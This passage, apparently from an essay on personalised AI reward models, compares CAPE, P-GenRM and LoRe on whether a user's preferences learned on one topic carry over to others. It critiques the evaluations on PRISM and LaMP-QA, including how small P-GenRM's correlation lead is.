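A user may want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a diagnosis. With fixed weights, the program can only average these preferences, just as a single set of weights averages the preferences of a calm driver and a hurried one. CAPE avoids this by starting afresh with each new task. It gives the example of someone who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology.

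P-GenRM writes new criteria for each prompt, so in principle it can adapt to the topic. For one PRISM user, it gave 15% of the weight to philosophical engagement and openness when the question was about moral responsibility. When the user asked for music recommendations, it kept openness but dropped philosophical engagement. But P-GenRM inferred both sets of criteria, and nobody asked the user whether they were right.

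The usual tests don't settle whether a model fitted to one user works on new topics. In LoRe's experiment on PRISM, the researchers trained on half of each person's conversations and tested on the other half, without separating them by topic. Zhang and colleagues did test their judge on a different data set, LaMP-QA, which contains questions about the arts, personal life and society. The judge saw three items from each user's history and scored answers from six language models. The researchers then compared its ranking of the six models with a ranking based on scores from three language models that had seen each user's detailed requirements. Two of those three were also among the six.

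The average rank correlation was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. With six models to rank, swapping two adjacent models changes a correlation by 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead is equivalent to one swap in one of the three subjects. The test used new people as well as new topics, and it ranked models instead of predicting anyone's choices. It therefore can't show whether one person's preferences carry over from music to medicine.

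If what is learned about a user on one topic doesn't carry over to others, the user must answer more questions as the number of topics grows. At CAPE's rate of five questions per task, 300 answers would cover 60 tasks.
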